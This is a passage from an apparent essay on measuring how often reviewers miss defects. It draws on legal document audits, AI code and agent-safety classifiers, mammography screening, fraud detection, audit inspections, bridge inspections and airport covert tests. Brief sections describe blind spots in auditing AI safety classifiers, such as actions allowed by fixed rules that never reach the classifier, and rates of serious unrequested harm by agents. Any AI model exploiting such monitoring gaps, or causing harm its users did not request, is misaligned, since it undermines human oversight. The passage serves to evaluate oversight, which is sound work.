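Checking the flagged cases as well still leaves the miss rate poorly constrained. In the running example, the reviewer's 1,090 flags include 90 real defects. If an audit of 3,000 passed cases finds no defects, that is consistent with a defect rate of up to 0.1 per cent among all 998,910 passed cases, or about 1,000 missed defects. The miss rate could then be as high as 1,000 of 1,090 defects, or 92 per cent, although the true rate in the example is 10 per cent.

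Lawyers have argued about this kind of audit for years. When a lawsuit requires a company to hand over relevant documents, software often helps to select them, and the opposing side wants to know how many it missed. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) compares two checks. The first estimates, to within 5 percentage points, the share of relevant documents that were found. It requires reading about 400 documents divided by the prevalence, or 40,000 if 1 per cent are relevant. The second checks only whether the miss rate is above 30 per cent. A sample of about 1,200 discarded documents would be enough to rule that out if none of them were relevant.

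Dimm still considers the test useless, despite the reduced reviewing, because it rejects so many good searches. A search that misses 10 per cent of relevant documents would pass only 29 per cent of the time, even though missing up to 30 per cent is acceptable. One borderline judgement can also reverse the result, and people who read almost nothing but irrelevant documents may start to overlook the relevant ones. Dimm's alternative samples from the whole collection in stages, based on the number of relevant documents found. For a target of finding about 75 per cent of relevant documents, it accepts the search if at least 24 of the first 25 relevant documents were among those handed over, rejects it if 14 or fewer were, and otherwise continues to as many as 400.

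An audit can also fail by sampling the wrong documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by an executive at a legal technology company, quotes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. In one of the study's two reviews, software chose which documents human reviewers would see and discarded the rest. A sample of the discarded documents contained nothing relevant, so the software reported that the process had found 100 per cent of relevant documents. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the process had treated each document, and put the figure at 64 per cent. The human reviewers had seen the missing documents and wrongly rejected them. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the collection held only 45,004 documents, so this was not a problem of scale.

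The same mistake is possible with AI reviewers that have several stages. Claude Code uses fixed rules to allow some actions, such as reading files, without sending them to the classifier. An audit of the actions the classifier approved would miss any dangerous action that those rules allowed.

### Counting incidents and complaints

Organisations often judge a review system by the problems that follow its reviews. One of the larger records of this kind comes from RADAR, a system at Meta that can approve and merge low-risk code changes without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, which caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes.

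This could reflect good reviewing, a low rate of defects in the changes RADAR handles, or both. RADAR accepts only changes that pass several filters, including a model that predicts which ones will cause incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags the riskiest 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Much of the fiftyfold difference could therefore exist before RADAR's AI reviewer reads any code. Adams and colleagues say that their comparison is not a causal estimate.

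Incident counts also leave out misses that do no visible harm, or whose harm nobody traces to the reviewer. Adams and colleagues note that developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that when several changes go live close together, it can be unclear which one caused an incident. If half of the 10 missed defects in the running example caused noticeable harm, and people traced half of those to the review, the log would contain two or three incidents. Complaints have the same weakness, since users can complain only about errors they discover.

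Evidence from hospitals suggests that the shortfall can be large. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* describes how inspectors at the US health department checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured harm events the inspectors had already identified. Of 266 events, 49 per cent were absent and it was unclear whether another 16 per cent had been captured, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Staff had not considered nearly half of the absent events to be harm. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, so counting only the serious incidents would not have solved the problem. The inspectors could measure the gap because they had a separate list of events. An organisation with only its own incident log cannot tell how large its undercount is.

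Incident records are still useful for decisions about a particular stream of work. RADAR may merge changes that an AI agent produces from a given set of instructions only if those instructions have a 60-day history with no incidents and a minimum number of merged changes. If 3,000 changes have gone live without an incident, then by the rule of three the incident rate for similar changes is below about 1 in 1,000, provided the log is complete. Meta can reasonably use that limit to decide whether to keep merging such changes, but not to infer how the reviewer would perform on riskier code.

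Anthropic has similar evidence from ordinary use of Claude Code. Among sessions that its safety pipeline flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with the 2.4 per cent already mentioned for those with the classifier. This favours the classifier, although users who choose manual approval may give their agents different work. Neither figure is a miss rate, because both are shares of flagged sessions, not of dangerous actions.

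### Separate limits for different errors

An assessor who wants a separate miss rate for each kind of error soon runs short of defects. Mohl and colleagues read flagged transcripts more often than unflagged ones, and the table gives their results for the GPT-5.4 scanners after correcting for this.

| Flaw in the test | Confirmed flaws | Estimated miss rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
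| The agent could find the answer | 62 | 30 per cent | 16 to 42 per cent |
| The required answer format was unclear | 20 | 75 per cent | 49 to 87 per cent |
| The agent could guess the answer | 19 | 7 per cent | 0 to 20 per cent |
| A tool was broken | 10 | 26 per cent | 0 to 58 per cent |

The people checking the scanners graded 742 transcripts to get these 111 flaws, and the last interval is still too wide to be very useful.

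Each separate limit on the miss rate needs its own defects. Anthropic's classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block, in four groups such as destroying or leaking data and weakening security. Certifying a 1 per cent limit for each group would take 4 × 299 = 1,196 dangerous actions without a miss, and certifying one for each of twenty rules would take 5,980. The 52 real actions average only 13 per group, and catching all 13 would still give an upper bound of about 21 per cent.

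Those totals allow a 5 per cent chance of error for each limit separately. An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence in all twenty limits at once can divide the 5 per cent equally among them, as with repeated looks, allowing 0.25 per cent for each. Each rule then needs 597 dangerous actions instead of 299, for a total of 11,940.

Splitting by severity requires even more reviews, because serious defects are usually the rarest. The running example has five serious defects, a prevalence of 1 in 200,000. Finding 299 serious defects at that rate would take about 60 million reviews. At 100,000 changes a day, OpenAI's code reviewer would need about 20 months to do that many, and someone would have to identify the serious defects among them.

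## How are radiologists' miss rates estimated?

Breast screening programmes estimate radiologists' miss rates from cancers that are diagnosed later. A woman whose mammogram looks normal has no further tests, so nobody knows at the time whether the radiologists missed a cancer. A missed cancer will often grow until she or her doctor notices it, and the diagnosis then goes into a cancer registry. Researchers link the registry to the screening records and count the cancers that followed a normal result.

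### Counting interval cancers

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If those tests confirm a cancer, it counts as screen-detected. Researchers then follow all the women until the next screening round or for a fixed period, usually two years. A cancer that doctors diagnose during this time, and that screening did not find, is an interval cancer. Sensitivity is then

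sensitivity = screen-detected cancers / (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)

and the miss rate is the number of interval cancers divided by the same total. In one group of 99,013 Dutch women, described in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), screening found 704 cancers and another 162 appeared in the interval. The sensitivity was 704/866, or 81 per cent, and the miss rate was 19 per cent, with an upper bound of about 21 per cent.

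Other programmes report similar or somewhat lower sensitivity. Radiologists found 210 of 256 cancers, or 82 per cent, among 32,980 Dutch women screened in 2019 (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 2026). Radiologists in the Region of Southern Denmark found 1,475 of 2,033 cancers, or 73 per cent (*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, 2023).

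These figures depend heavily on the length of the follow-up. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme, of which 44 were found in the first year and 75 in the second. If interval cancers in Southern Denmark followed the same pattern, stopping after one year would have raised the measured sensitivity there from 73 to about 88 per cent. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports an average sensitivity of 87 per cent for American radiologists, but it used a one-year window, so this figure is not evidence that they miss fewer cancers than Danish radiologists.

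### Which interval cancers were misses?

An interval cancer is not necessarily a radiologist's mistake. The tumour may have been too small to see at screening, or it may have started growing afterwards. Dense breast tissue can also hide even a large tumour. To separate these cases from oversights, radiologists re-examine the old mammogram for signs of the cancer.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this kind in Norway. Three experienced radiologists examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, along with the later diagnostic images and the location of each tumour, and sorted the cancers into four categories.

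| Category | What the screening image showed at the site of the cancer | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | An obvious abnormality | 8 (17 per cent) |
| Minimal sign, significant | A subtle abnormality that would not necessarily justify a recall | 10 (22 per cent) |
| Minimal sign, non-specific | A vague finding that did not justify a recall | 9 (20 per cent) |
| True negative | Nothing that justified a recall | 19 (41 per cent) |

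In 17 of the 19 true negatives, doctors diagnosed the cancer more than a year after screening, as one would expect if many of those tumours were new.

A tumour is easier to see if you know where it is. To try to limit this hindsight, Subelack and colleagues mixed 90 normal mammograms in with the interval cancers and didn't tell the reviewing radiologists where the tumours were. The reviewers would have recalled 37 of the 119 women with interval cancers (31 per cent). But the original radiologists had flagged 15 of those 37 at screening, and further tests had failed to find the cancer, so they had wrongly passed at most 22 of the 119 (18 per cent). Moshina and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which the share of missed cancers ranged from 4 to 40 per cent, depending on the method.

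The miss rate depends on which interval cancers count as misses. If the Norwegian proportions applied to the 558 interval cancers in Southern Denmark, counting only obvious oversights would give a miss rate of about 6 per cent. Adding the cancers with significant minimal signs would raise it to 13 per cent, and counting every interval cancer gives 27 per cent. The lowest figure is the fairest measure of a radiologist's carefulness, while the highest is closer to what a woman needs to know about a normal result. An assessor of an AI reviewer must likewise decide whether to count any errors that cannot be detected from the material the reviewer receives.

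Counting interval cancers also leaves out some real misses. If radiologists overlook a slow-growing tumour in one screening round, it may cause no symptoms before they find it in the next, and it then counts as screen-detected. In a Norwegian trial described in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (2024), five radiologists looked for such cases without knowing which women had cancer. At least two of them flagged the earlier mammogram for 39 of 91 cancers found in the next round. At least two also flagged 43 of 90 negative mammograms, so they may have flagged many of the 39 for reasons unrelated to the cancer.

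### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, the trial of AI in breast screening mentioned earlier, had interval cancers as its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists.

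Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after reading the mammogram without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

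*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with Hernström and colleagues' earlier figures and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
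|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 per cent | 73.8 per cent |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5 per cent | 98.5 per cent |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support could have cut interval cancers by about a third or increased them by almost a fifth. The researchers had aimed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, their non-inferiority margin, and narrowly succeeded. A standard formula reproduces the published interval. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the same formula gives an upper end of 1.21, which exceeds the margin.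 The result was this close because the trial, despite including almost 106,000 women, produced only 175 interval cancers.

The numbers are smaller still for the more aggressive types of interval cancer, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. The same formula gives an interval for the ratio from 0.49 to 1.08, so this apparently large reduction could be due to chance.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. The confidence interval is 76.4 to 84.2 per cent with AI and 68.9 to 78.3 per cent without, and a difference this large would arise only about 3 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally sensitive. Most of the gain comes from extra cancers found at screening, because the AI group had 76 more of these but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

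These figures also suggest that follow-up missed some cancers in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest are probably cancers that radiologists in the control group missed and that were still undiagnosed at the end of follow-up. If the control group had as many cancers as the AI group, its radiologists found about 63 per cent of them, not 73.8 per cent.

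Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial doesn't give a miss rate for the software alone, because a radiologist could catch a cancer that the software had scored low or dismiss one that it had marked. The AI group also includes 342 women whose mammograms the software failed to process and who received standard reading instead. The 80.5 per cent figure applies to radiologists working with version 1.7.0 of the software under the trial's rules. It took almost five years to obtain, from the first participant to the final publication.

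### When only flagged cases get the definitive test

Researchers can test software by itself on old mammograms, as Larsen and colleagues did, but the radiologists' original decisions affect the results. If the software flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, the researchers will record a false alarm unless the cancer was diagnosed during follow-up, because the woman had no biopsy at the time.

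This is a form of verification bias, which arises when a reviewer's verdict influences which cases get the definitive test. Without follow-up in breast screening, the only known cancers would be those in recalled women, so the radiologists' sensitivity would always appear to be 100 per cent.

A second reader reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Screening mammography: benefit of double reading by breast density* (2018) reports that, of 54,808 women screened in the Copenhagen region, follow-up showed that 578 had cancer. The first reader had flagged 379 of them, a sensitivity of 66 per cent, and the two readers' joint decision had identified 416. Measured only against those 416, the first reader's sensitivity could have appeared as high as 91 per cent. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, describe an Australian audit with this weakness, which does not count a cancer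 as a miss if both readers passed it, even if radiologists find it in the next round.

One solution is to give the definitive test to a sample of the passed cases and adjust for the sampling. The standard adjustment is the Begg and Greenes correction, published in 1983. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women and recall 300. All 300 have the definitive test, but only a tenth of the others do.

| | Women | Women tested | Cancers found |
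|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Passed | 9,700 | 970 | 2 |

Counting only the women who had the test gives a miss rate of 2/62, or 3 per cent. But the 970 tested women represent all 9,700 who were passed, so the 2 cancers among them stand for about 20. The corrected miss rate is

20 / (60 + 20) = 25 per cent

The false alarm rate, by contrast, falls after correction. Among the tested women without cancer, 240 of 1,208 had been recalled, or 20 per cent. The corrected rate is 240 of 9,920, or 2.4 per cent.

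The correction removes the bias, but the estimate of 20 missed cancers is still very uncertain because it is based on only two. A 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 72 missed cancers, or a miss rate between 4 and 55 per cent.

The correction also requires the tested women to be typical of all those the radiologists passed. Suppose that women who had found a lump were more likely to ask for the test, so that 10 of the 20 missed cancers were among the 970. The correction would scale these 10 up to 100 and give a miss rate of 63 per cent. If researchers had recorded who had a lump, they could apply the correction separately to women with and without one. Checking the cases an AI reviewer passed requires no biopsy, so an assessor can often avoid this problem by choosing which of them to check at random.

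### How much do individual radiologists differ?

Individual radiologists miss more cancers than pairs do. The 21 radiologists in van der Waal and colleagues' study flagged cancer in 236 of 315 readings, or 75 per cent, compared with 82 per cent after double reading. An older Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number of readers on screening outcome* (2009), reports an average of 64 per cent for single readers, ranging from 51.5 to 75.0 per cent. Radiologists who recalled more women tended to find a larger share of the cancers, but experience was not correlated with the cancer detection rate.

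The sensitivity of the American radiologists in Miglioretti and colleagues' study ranged from 65 to 100 per cent. Part of that spread must be chance, because each radiologist had read an average of only 26 mammograms with cancer in three years, and some had read only 10. A radiologist with a true sensitivity of 87 per cent has a 25 per cent chance of catching all 10 of 10 cancers. Even after catching all 10, the upper bound on a radiologist's miss rate would be 26 per cent. But the differences in the older Dutch study were too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

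Even a large registry may include few cancers for many of its radiologists. *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation* describes a Stockholm study of 110 radiologists, with 4,723 cancers among 418,041 women. The 86 radiologists with the lowest volumes read only 18 per cent of the mammograms. If the cancers were spread evenly across all mammograms, these 86 would have seen an average of about 10 cancers each between 2008 and 2015, and the 24 busiest about 160 each.

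Estimating one radiologist's miss rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 cancers if the true rate is 25 per cent. Soh and colleagues put the incidence at about 7 cancers per 1,000 women, so the radiologist would need to read about 41,000 mammograms. At 5,000 a year, that would take eight years, and the radiologist's skill could change in the meantime.

### Do test sets predict performance in the clinic?

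Test sets provide more cancers in less time. All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* Twice a year, it gives them 60 mammograms, including an unusually large number of difficult cancers. Typically about a third of the cases are cancers, so a reader sees about 40 a year. In ordinary screening, a reader would have to read nearly 6,000 mammograms to see as many, and would wait years to learn about the misses.

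Scores on these tests correlate only weakly with performance in the clinic. *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared 536 readers' misses in PERFORMS with their misses in ordinary screening over three years. The correlation was 0.228, so test scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in clinical misses. Random variation in small counts probably weakened the correlation, and a clinical miss counted only if the second reader caught it. Still, the paper's conclusion that the test "accurately reflects" clinical performance is too strong if the test is used to predict how individual readers will perform.

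Miglioretti and colleagues found that a test's mix of cases affects how well it predicts radiologists' clinical sensitivity. They gave 83 radiologists tests of about 110 mammograms. When a test contained 15 cancers that were relatively hard to detect, the correlation between test and clinical sensitivity was 0.46, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.69. When it contained 30 cancers, the correlation was close to zero. A test with a more realistic share of cancers may predict clinical performance better, partly because people may search differently when what they are looking for is rare.

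Average sensitivity also differed, at 69 per cent on the tests, measured against the recalls that an expert panel considered appropriate, and 87 per cent in the clinic. The test cases were probably just harder than average, and the gap does not mean that radiologists read less carefully in tests. When Miglioretti and colleagues used actual cancer diagnoses as the standard, sensitivity on the different tests ranged from 72 to 83 per cent. Radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms in the clinic had scored 73 to 83 per cent.

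Soh and colleagues had ten expert readers each reread, under test conditions, about 200 mammogram cases they had read in the clinic. Agreement between their test and clinical decisions was between 0.69 and 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.77 for another group who took one of the tests twice, so moving from the clinic to a test changed decisions only slightly more than rereading did.

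Soh and colleagues warn that tests may inflate sensitivity, but their selection of cases could have produced the same effect. They chose up to half of the cancers in each reader's set because that reader had missed them in the clinic. On a second viewing, the reader would probably catch some of them without being any more careful.

Test sets are better suited to finding unusually weak readers. In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) identified 2.7 per cent of participants as having extremely low cancer detection. A programme can offer such readers more training without knowing exactly how many cancers they miss in practice.

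AI systems can take the same tests much faster. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) tested an AI system on all 600 cases from ten PERFORMS tests that human readers had taken between 2012 and 2023, so the system can be compared directly with people on identical cases. To estimate the system's miss rate in ordinary screening from its score, researchers would also need to know how hard the test cancers are to detect compared with those in the screened population.

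## How are auditors' and inspectors' miss rates estimated?

Nobody can count all the frauds that auditors miss, because many are never discovered. Following up patients reveals many missed cancers, but a fraud can stop quietly or continue for years behind accounts that look normal. Researchers therefore know how many frauds were detected but not how many occurred. Bridge inspectors and airport screeners also miss things that nobody finds later, but testers can measure their miss rates by supplying cracks and weapons for them to find.

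### Estimating hidden fraud after Arthur Andersen's collapse

In late 2001 an accounting scandal at the energy company Enron destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and the new auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists, investors and the companies' own staff also became more suspicious.

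In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 companies that had other auditors, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred these frauds.

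The method makes two assumptions: that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients. If both hold, then

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The published figures imply that auditors exposed 7 frauds among the former Andersen clients (2.0 per cent) and 14 among the other companies (0.58 per cent), a ratio of 0.29. They also imply 51 restatements, which are corrections of more than clerical errors in published accounts, among the former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent) and 117 among the other companies (4.9 per cent), a ratio of 0.34. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that one-third of fraud is normally detected, with a 95 per cent interval from 24 to 45 per cent.

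That interval is narrow mainly because there were 168 restatements, and a restatement need not involve fraud. For the 21 frauds that auditors exposed, a standard formula gives an interval from 12 to 73 per cent. Estimates based on two other measures were higher, at 47 per cent for shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud and 52 per cent for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). There is good evidence that a lot of fraud goes undetected, but the one-third figure is less certain than the published interval suggests.

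The second assumption is probably false, which would make the 33 per cent estimate too high. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm, so some frauds may have stayed hidden. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of frauds, the share normally detected would be 0.8 × 33, or 26 per cent. Any extra scrutiny of the other companies after Enron would also inflate the estimate. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat one-third as an upper limit.

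An error in the first assumption could distort the estimate more. If Andersen's clients had committed more fraud than other companies, the excess would be counted as better detection. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also found no significant difference between the groups in the frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. But for shareholder lawsuits, the later comparison gave a ratio of 0.63 from only 53 cases, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

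In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the same three economists found that employees, the media and industry regulators played a large part in exposing fraud. The one-third therefore reflects everyone's efforts together, and even a perfect estimate of this kind would not give an auditor's miss rate. The closest figure to an auditor's sensitivity is the 29 per cent, which compares ordinary auditors with newly appointed and suspicious ones, but it leaves out any fraud that even the suspicious auditors could not find.

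Auditing a random sample of the cases an AI reviewer passed removes the need for the first assumption, but the second is still needed, that the audit finds every defect in the sampled cases.

### Why a deficient audit is not a miss

Regulators also check auditors by inspecting their files. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed US companies, published its latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026. It found serious deficiencies in 8 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2025 at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5 per cent for Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent for PwC and 13 per cent for KPMG. The two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and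 33 per cent. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of inspected audits of brokerage firms.

These percentages describe how well auditors supported their opinions, not how often the opinions were wrong. As PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains, a serious deficiency means that the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, the firm tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to calculate some of a company's revenue, and checked too small a sample in one business unit. The inspectors did not identify an incorrect opinion in any of the three. They often cannot tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its books. An auditor can also do every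 required test and still miss a well-hidden fraud.

The deficiency rate also has the wrong denominator for a miss rate, because it is a share of inspected audits, not of misstated accounts. The inspected audits also do not represent all of a firm's work. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, the PCAOB chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team that studies particular topics. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for their risk. The lack of deficiencies in the random group is encouraging, but a sample of 12 still leaves an upper bound of 22 per cent on the deficiency rate.

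A change in the inspectors can alter the share of audits found deficient as easily as a change in the auditors can. At EY, the number of deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability that a fall this large happened by chance at 1 in 6,000. It also notes that the Big Four rate was 8 per cent, when earlier trends pointed to 14 to 17 per cent, and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget.

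The author admits that this explanation is speculative, and better auditing could account for at least part of the fall. The published rates fit either explanation. Having the current inspectors regrade some of the 2024 files, without seeing the original findings, would help to tell them apart. The same check would be useful whenever people's judgements determine which of an AI reviewer's decisions count as misses.

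### Trials with known cracks

Engineers can make the defects that they want inspectors to find. In a probability-of-detection trial, inspectors examine test pieces without knowing which ones contain cracks. The organisers know the size and position of every crack, so they can count the misses directly and fit a curve that relates detection to crack size. A simple version is

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = α + βa

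where POD is the probability of detection, *a* is the length of the crack, and the trial data determine α and β. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of detection. If β is positive, longer cracks are easier to find.

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at Purdue University. The researchers built a frame that imitated a two-span highway bridge and hung steel specimens from it, about 25 feet above the ground. Thirty trained bridge inspectors examined 147 painted specimens from a lift, taking just over four hours on average. The specimens contained 70 cracks between half an inch and 5⅜ inches long.

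On average, the inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks, a miss rate of about 35 per cent. The best inspector found 60 and the worst found 22. If all 30 inspectors had been equally good, their counts would typically have ranged from about 38 to 54 by chance, so most of the spread reflects real differences between them. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that did not exist. Inspectors with more false alarms did not find more real cracks, in contrast to the pattern among Dutch radiologists. More experienced inspectors did very slightly worse.

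According to the fitted curve, an inspector has a 50 per cent chance of finding a 1-inch crack and a 90 per cent chance of finding a 5½-inch crack, which is slightly longer than any in the trial. With the simple formula above, these two points would imply about a 73 per cent chance for a 3-inch crack. The inspectors varied too much for Campbell and colleagues to put a 95 per cent confidence bound on the 5½-inch figure.

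A crack's length only partly predicted how hard it was to find. All 30 inspectors missed the same 3¼-inch crack, while 23 of them found the smallest crack, which was at a rivet hole. An average miss rate for all 3-inch cracks would hide a type that every inspector misses, and an AI reviewer's average miss rate for serious bugs could likewise hide a type that it always misses.

The trial produced 2,100 results, one for each inspector on each crack. The sample is still 70 cracks, because repeated inspections add no new ones, according to AFGROW, an online engineering handbook.

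Conditions mattered even more than the choice of inspector. Eleven inspectors first looked at the structure from the ground, as in a routine inspection, and found an average of 4 per cent of the cracks, some of which were impossible to see from there. Eleven inspectors working close up found only 11 per cent of the cracks in unpainted weathering steel, where rust gradually covered them. A miss rate certified on the painted specimens would be a poor guide to the miss rate in either task.

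Campbell and colleagues recommend that every inspector take a practical test, perhaps with a pass mark of 70 per cent. This would identify the weakest inspectors, but a score of 70 per cent is only an estimate of an inspector's true detection rate. For the test to certify a detection rate of at least 70 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an inspector would have to find 56 of the 70 cracks, or 80 per cent.

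NASA requires a certificate of this kind for inspections of metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crew. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) explain in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* that the inspection must be shown, with 95 per cent confidence, to have a detection probability of at least 90 per cent. An inspector can demonstrate this by finding 29 out of 29 flaws of a chosen size, the number that the earlier calculation gives for a miss rate of at most 10 per cent. An inspector with a detection probability of 91 per cent, the average for the longest cracks in the Purdue trial, would pass this test only about 6 per cent of the time.

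The alternative is to test at least 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes and use a curve to find the smallest size that meets the standard. AFGROW reports that the US Air Force prefers this method because the whole curve is more useful than a result for one size. Both methods also require flawless test pieces, because otherwise an inspector could pass by declaring every piece flawed.

Even 29 flawed specimens can be hard to make, so Koshti and colleagues propose a method that can use as few as 10. It works only with instruments whose signal grows with the size of the flaw. The tester measures how far each signal exceeds the threshold for reporting a flaw, rather than recording only a hit or a miss. If the signals follow a normal distribution, 10 flaws are enough when the average signal is at least 2.36 standard deviations above the threshold.

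An assessor could try the same approach with an AI reviewer that gives each case a score. However, the saving depends on the assumed distribution, and 10 scores are too few to show whether a small group of unusual defects scores so far below the rest that the reviewer would miss them.

### Covert tests and projected threats

Airport security agencies measure misses by sending investigators through checkpoints with simulated weapons or explosives. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Kerley and Cook reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017) that checkpoints had failed more than half of a new round of tests. Asked whether the failure rate was 80 per cent, a source told them they were "in the ballpark".

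Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* quotes the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general as saying that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had similar results from its own tests before one of these rounds. Because two sets of testers got similar results, the failures are less likely to have been due to chance. But a failed test may be the fault of a screener, a machine or a procedure, so these figures measure the miss rate of the whole checkpoint.

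The government keeps most details of these tests secret. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report from 2019, leaves out the test results. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent round of covert tests, which the inspector general reported on in November 2025. Investigators questioned whether the machines could detect threats in footwear now that passengers keep their shoes on. The department classified one key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. No failure rate from this round is public.

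Nobody outside the government can calculate a confidence interval without the number of tests. Eight failures in 10 tests would give a 95 per cent interval from 44 to 97 per cent, while 80 in 100 would give one from 71 to 87 per cent. Outsiders also need to know how well the investigators hid the items. A test that exploits a known weakness can help fix it, but its failure rate may be much higher than the rate for ordinary smuggling attempts.

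Screeners also face a more frequent test at the X-ray machine, where software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports use this to measure performance and to give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Because the software can test one person many times, it can estimate each screener's miss rate. But it tests only the reading of X-ray images, so it would not show whether a passenger had carried a weapon through the body scanner.

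### People miss more when targets are rare

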